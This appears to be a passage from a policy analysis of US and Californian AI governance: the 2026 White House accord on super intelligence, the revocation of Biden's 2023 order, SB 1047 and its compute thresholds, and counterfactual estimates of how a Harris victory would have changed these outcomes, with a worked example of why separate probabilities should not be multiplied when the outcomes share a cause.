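He did so again on 29 September, when he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The companies promised four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The government does not appoint the auditors or prescribe a testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). At the time, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order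 and industry accord*).

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 | Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Yes | No | No |
| Which models? | Above 10^26 operations | Those with advanced hacking skills | Signatories' most advanced models |
| What does the government receive? | Reports on training, security and tests | Access for up to 30 days | No regular reports |
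| Who checks the company's claims? | Nobody outside, by rule | Government testers | An auditor the company hires |

Trump's two measures go further than Biden's order in one respect. They provide for people outside a company to examine its models or controls, while Biden's order mostly had companies report their own results. However, the accord is a promise with no legal force, whereas companies were legally required to report under Biden's order.

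The accord most resembles the voluntary safety commitments that Biden obtained before his order. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) points out that similar companies made those commitments in July and September 2023. Federal policy has in effect returned to that approach, with audits and board committees added.

On 3 December 2026, administration officials met representatives of the companies, who agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The White House said that board committees "will aim" to meet by that date too (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Trump has also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which adopted its charter in October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026).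 The task force's report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due around the beginning of February.

If the auditors publish critical findings and companies change their plans as a result, the accord will have done something that Biden's reports were never designed to do. So far the signatories have only made promises. They also compete with one another, and the accord has no penalty for the first to cut corners.

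Congress could make audits compulsory through the FRONTIER Act, and a later president could not then cancel them by executive order. But the two parties still disagree about how far that bill should limit state laws. The author estimates a 5% to 20% chance that compulsory federal reporting, testing or auditing of the most capable models will be in force by the end of 2027. A serious accident could quickly raise that chance.

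### Estimates for the revocation and its effect

All the ranges are the author's own. "No compulsory reports" means that, at the end of 2026, no federal rule requires developers to report on their largest training runs.

| Outcome to explain | What changes | Nearness | Dependence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation by the end of January 2025 | Harris wins | 0.4–0.55 | 0.97–1 | 0.39–0.55 |
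| Revocation on the first day | Another Republican wins | 0.05–0.15 | 0.3–0.6 | 0.02–0.09 |
| Revocation by the end of 2025 | Another Republican wins | 0.05–0.15 | 0.1–0.25 | 0.01–0.04 |
| Revocation by the end of 2025 | Trump wins without technology backers | 0.15–0.3 | 0.01–0.05 | 0–0.02 |
| No compulsory reports | Harris wins | 0.4–0.55 | 0.6–0.85 | 0.24–0.47 |
| No compulsory reports | Another Republican wins | 0.05–0.15 | 0.1–0.3 | 0.01–0.05 |
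| No compulsory reports | Trump wins without technology backers | 0.15–0.3 | 0.05–0.2 | 0.01–0.06 |

A Harris victory might only have postponed the revocation. If Congress had still passed no law, the next Republican president could have revoked the order just as easily, perhaps in January 2029. By then, though, the government would have had five years of reports, and the Commerce Department might have finished a rule that a president could not revoke just by signing an order.

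## How the four decisions affected one another

A Harris victory in 2024 would have kept Biden's order in place and let her decide which chips Nvidia could sell to China, so the order and the chip controls depended partly on the same votes. The order affected SB 1047 more directly. California's legislators took numbers from it, and companies then cited it as a reason to reject the bill. The separate estimates of each decision's chances therefore don't show how likely any combination of outcomes was.

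### How 10^26 reached California

Scott Wiener published an outline of SB 1047 in September 2023, according to his 2024 letter to Representative Zoe Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. Biden signed his order at the end of October, and Wiener introduced the full bill the following February. Because the outline came first, the idea for the bill can't have come from the order, but the bill's compute threshold probably did. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted in April 2024 that the bill used the order's threshold, as did lawyers writing on Inside Global Tech.

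Wiener justified 10^26 to the committee by saying that the largest existing models had used only about 10^25 operations and already showed warning signs, so it was prudent to test anything much larger. That reasoning could have led him to 10^26 without the executive order. But the bill also defined a computing cluster by a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, the same figure as in the order. Copying from the order explains both numbers, while Wiener's argument explains only the first.

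The author estimates a 0.3 to 0.6 chance that SB 1047 would have used a threshold other than 10^26 operations if Biden's order had used 10^25. The effect would have been small by the time the bill passed, because a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train. At $1 per 10^18 operations, a model trained with 10^25 operations costs $10 million, so the bill still wouldn't have covered it.

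California kept the 2023 executive order's training threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 53, eight months after Trump revoked the order. A supporter quoted in the California Legislature's analysis of the bill defended the threshold as a way to single out companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

The order's link to the EU AI Act is weaker. Spain proposed a compute threshold before Biden signed the order and set it at 10^26 four weeks afterwards. The order may have supplied that figure, but the timing is the main evidence for it. The negotiators eventually chose 10^25.

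In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations "comparable" to California's, which was ten times higher. The committee estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computation that SB 1047 required, which put them near the EU's threshold and well below California's. It mentioned the EU figure while arguing that a state agency should be able to update California's threshold, because a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day prove dangerous, and 10^26 might look harmless once developers were using a thousand times as much.

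### Europe as an example and a warning

California's Senate Judiciary Committee was also looking at the AI Act when it worked with Wiener on a definition of artificial intelligence. Much of the wording matches the EU's. But the EU's definition is very close to another that the committee quoted, from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The shared wording therefore doesn't prove that California borrowed from the EU.

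Opponents of SB 1047 used Europe as a warning. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren wrote that companies might leave California or withhold their models from it. She cited Meta's decision not to release some advanced models in Europe. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would not apply for another year, so Meta's decision was weak evidence of their effects. Wiener replied that his bill covered any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. Under that rule, a company could not escape the bill just by moving its offices, but this reply did not address the risk that companies would withhold models.

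After Trump revoked the order, a Sacramento Bee op-ed posted on a state senator's website, *Now that Trump has undone the AI Executive Order*, urged California to follow the EU's example. Both sides could thus cite Europe, but there is little sign that its example changed anyone's vote.

### The argument for leaving AI to Washington

The executive order did more for the opponents of SB 1047. In its letter to Wiener of 21 August, OpenAI (2024) called the order a "landmark" and argued that federal agencies, including the AI Safety Institute, were better placed to handle national security risks. It also brought the chip rules into the California debate by arguing that decisions about open and closed models overlap with export controls, which only the federal government can manage. The next day, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to Newsom that the bill "would duplicate the federal efforts" (*Newsom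 Letter SB 1047*, 2024).

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) made a similar case to the speaker of the California Assembly, but they wanted the state to defer to Congress. They pointed out that they had defended California's privacy and clean air rules against federal override, so they did not always side with Washington.

The duplication argument had two weaknesses. Biden's order could not keep a dangerous model off the market, which SB 1047 could have done, and a president could revoke it at any time. "Any executive order can be changed by any president," Wiener said in June 2024, in Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears of another Donald Trump presidency*. Fear of a revocation gave Wiener a reason to continue with the bill, but it can't have been why he started it, despite the headline, because his outline came before both the order and Trump's promise to cancel it.

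On the day of the veto, Lofgren said that "Congress and the Administration are both moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024)). By then Trump had been promising to revoke the 2023 executive order for almost ten months, and the presidential race was close to even. Anyone who treated the order as a substitute for SB 1047 was accepting roughly a 50 percent chance that the order would be revoked within four months. Transformer called federal legislation "a pipe dream" at the time, and Congress has still not passed a law with duties comparable to SB 1047's.

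In his veto message, Newsom cited the AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks as an example of the careful approach he wanted. He also wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. Biden's executive order and the institute gave him an example to cite, but he would have faced the lobbying and worried about open-source developers without them. The author estimates only a 2% to 10% chance that Newsom would have signed the bill if Biden had never signed the order.

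After the order was revoked, the argument shifted in favor of state regulation. Wiener said in January 2025 that protecting the public was "going to have to happen at the state level" (Playbook's *A State's Issue*).

### If Harris had won in November 2024

The smallest change to history that would elect Harris is to shift enough votes on 5 November 2024 and leave everything before that day as it was. By then, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 five weeks earlier, the EU had adopted the AI Act in May, and the original chip export rule was two years old. Harris could therefore have changed only what people did next about these three decisions.

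The executive order would have survived if Kamala Harris had won the 2024 election. GZERO Media's *What Kamala Harris means for AI*, FedScoop and Brookings' *What does the 2024 election mean for the future of AI governance* all expected her to continue Biden's approach. All three relied on her record as vice-president, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be.

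On chips, the law firm Mintz (2024) thought Harris would probably keep limiting China's access to American AI. Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI* considered it almost certain that export controls would continue, whoever won. They did continue, but the article did not suggest that Trump would license the H200.

A Harris administration might at times have been less strict than Trump's. For example, it might have let Chinese companies keep buying the H20 chip in the spring of 2025, when Trump briefly stopped the sales. The diffusion rule is harder to judge, because officials who expected to stay in office might have negotiated longer with the chip companies and partner governments that disliked it. A softer rule seems more likely than the published version or no rule at all.

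The demand for state laws is the least clear part of this counterfactual. With the order in force, OpenAI and the Chamber of Commerce could have kept telling governors that Washington was already handling AI regulation. *States maintain lead on AI regulation in Trump era* (2024), published ten days after the election, suggested that repealing the order might speed up the states' efforts, which implies that keeping it might have slowed them. A Democratic president would also have stood in the way of a Newsom presidential run in 2028, and it is hard to say how that would have affected his view of a safety bill.

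But states were already moving toward AI laws before the revocation. On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom appointed the experts whose report led to SB 53. A policy analyst quoted in ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* expected other states to copy SB 1047 or do something similar in their next sessions. The revocation also didn't make a California law certain, and The Markup's *Trump wants even looser AI guardrails* (2024) doubted that the state would push back. Newsom's willingness to wait depended on Congress acting, and even if Harris had won, a Republican Senate was unlikely to pass a safety law.

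Under Harris, state lawmakers would also have avoided Trump's December 2025 order against their laws (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025). Companies would still have asked Congress to override the states, since OpenAI was already complaining of a "patchwork" of state laws in August 2024. But the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that federal preemption needs a bipartisan compromise even now, and a divided government under Harris would have needed one at least as much.

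The chances in the last column are the author's own.

| Outcome | What happened | Chance of the same if Harris had won |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 vetoed; EU model rules adopted | Both before the election | 1 |
| Order revoked by the end of January 2025 | Revoked on the first day | 0–0.03 |
| Diffusion rule dropped before taking effect | Dropped in May 2025 | 0.15–0.4 |
| H200 licensed for China by the end of 2026 | Licensed | 0.03–0.15 |
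| At least one state has enacted rules for frontier developers by the end of 2026 | Three states | 0.75–0.9 |

### Why multiplying the separate chances fails

Suppose someone asked on the eve of the election how likely it was that both the order and strict chip controls would survive until the end of 2026. "Strict" means here that the government still refuses to license chips as powerful as the ones the 2022 rule stopped. The following chances are assumptions for the sake of the example:

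- Harris wins with a chance of 0.5.
- The order survives with a chance of 0.95 if she wins and 0.02 if Trump does.
- Strict chip controls survive with a chance of 0.85 if she wins and 0.3 if Trump does.
- Once the winner is known, the two outcomes are independent.

Taken separately, the chances are

order: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.485

chip controls: 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.575.

Multiplying them gives about 0.28. That treats the order and the chip controls as if each had its own election. But there was only one, so the right method is to work out the chance under each winner first and then combine them:

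0.5 × 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.3 ≈ 0.41.

| What survives | One election for both | Multiplying the separate chances |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Only the order | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Only strict chip controls | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Neither | 0.35 | 0.22 |

(The columns add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding.)

The executive order and the chip controls tend to survive or fall together because their outcomes share a cause. The chance that both survive or both fall is about 0.75, whereas multiplying their separate chances as if they were independent gives 0.5. Someone who learned only that the order had survived should raise the chance that the chip controls survived from 0.575 to about 0.84, because the order's survival would mean Harris had almost certainly won.

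The size of the error depends on how much the election matters to each outcome:

0.5 × 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.02) × (0.85 − 0.3) ≈ 0.13.

If either difference were zero, multiplying would introduce no error. The assumption most worth disputing is therefore the 0.3 for chip controls under Trump. The day before the vote, Chatham House's *Harris and Trump's shared goal masks a fundamental AI policy divide* (2024) expected security concerns and rivalry with China to weigh heavily on either president. A reader persuaded by this might have put the figure at 0.7, which would reduce the error to about 0.03.

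A shared cause can also make two outcomes less likely to occur together. Suppose the chance of a state law for frontier developers was 0.8 under Harris and 0.95 under Trump, because his revocation of the order increased demand for one. The chance of having both the order and a state law would then be about 0.39. Multiplying their separate chances would give 0.42, which is too high.

The 2020 election linked decisions in the same way. If Trump had won, the chip ban would have been less certain, and Biden would not have signed the executive order that SB 1047 copied from and Trump later revoked.

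### Public attention after ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 was another shared cause, because it brought AI to the attention of voters and politicians in many countries at once. It came before the European Parliament's rules for foundation models, Biden's order and the first outline of SB 1047, but too late to influence the original chip rule or the EU governments' first drafts on general-purpose AI.

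The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047 shows one way attention to AI risk turned into legislation. It quotes two open letters from 2023. The first asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In the second, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined leading researchers in comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety organised the second letter, and its political arm later co-sponsored SB 1047.

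The author estimates a 0.5 to 0.8 chance that Biden would not have signed a comparable order by the end of 2023 if nothing like ChatGPT had reached the public until late that year. The chance that no bill like SB 1047 would have reached Newsom in 2024 is a little higher, at 0.6 to 0.85, because Wiener needed public concern to get a new and contested idea through two houses. Neither estimate is close to 1 because governments had already worked on AI before ChatGPT, and other capable models were on their way.

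These estimates assume the same scenario as the 0.4 to 0.7 chance that the EU would have had no additional tier for the most capable models. A delay to ChatGPT alone could have prevented all three, so their success within two years is weaker evidence of independent demand for regulation than it seems. The revocation depended on ChatGPT only because Biden had to sign the order before Trump could revoke it.
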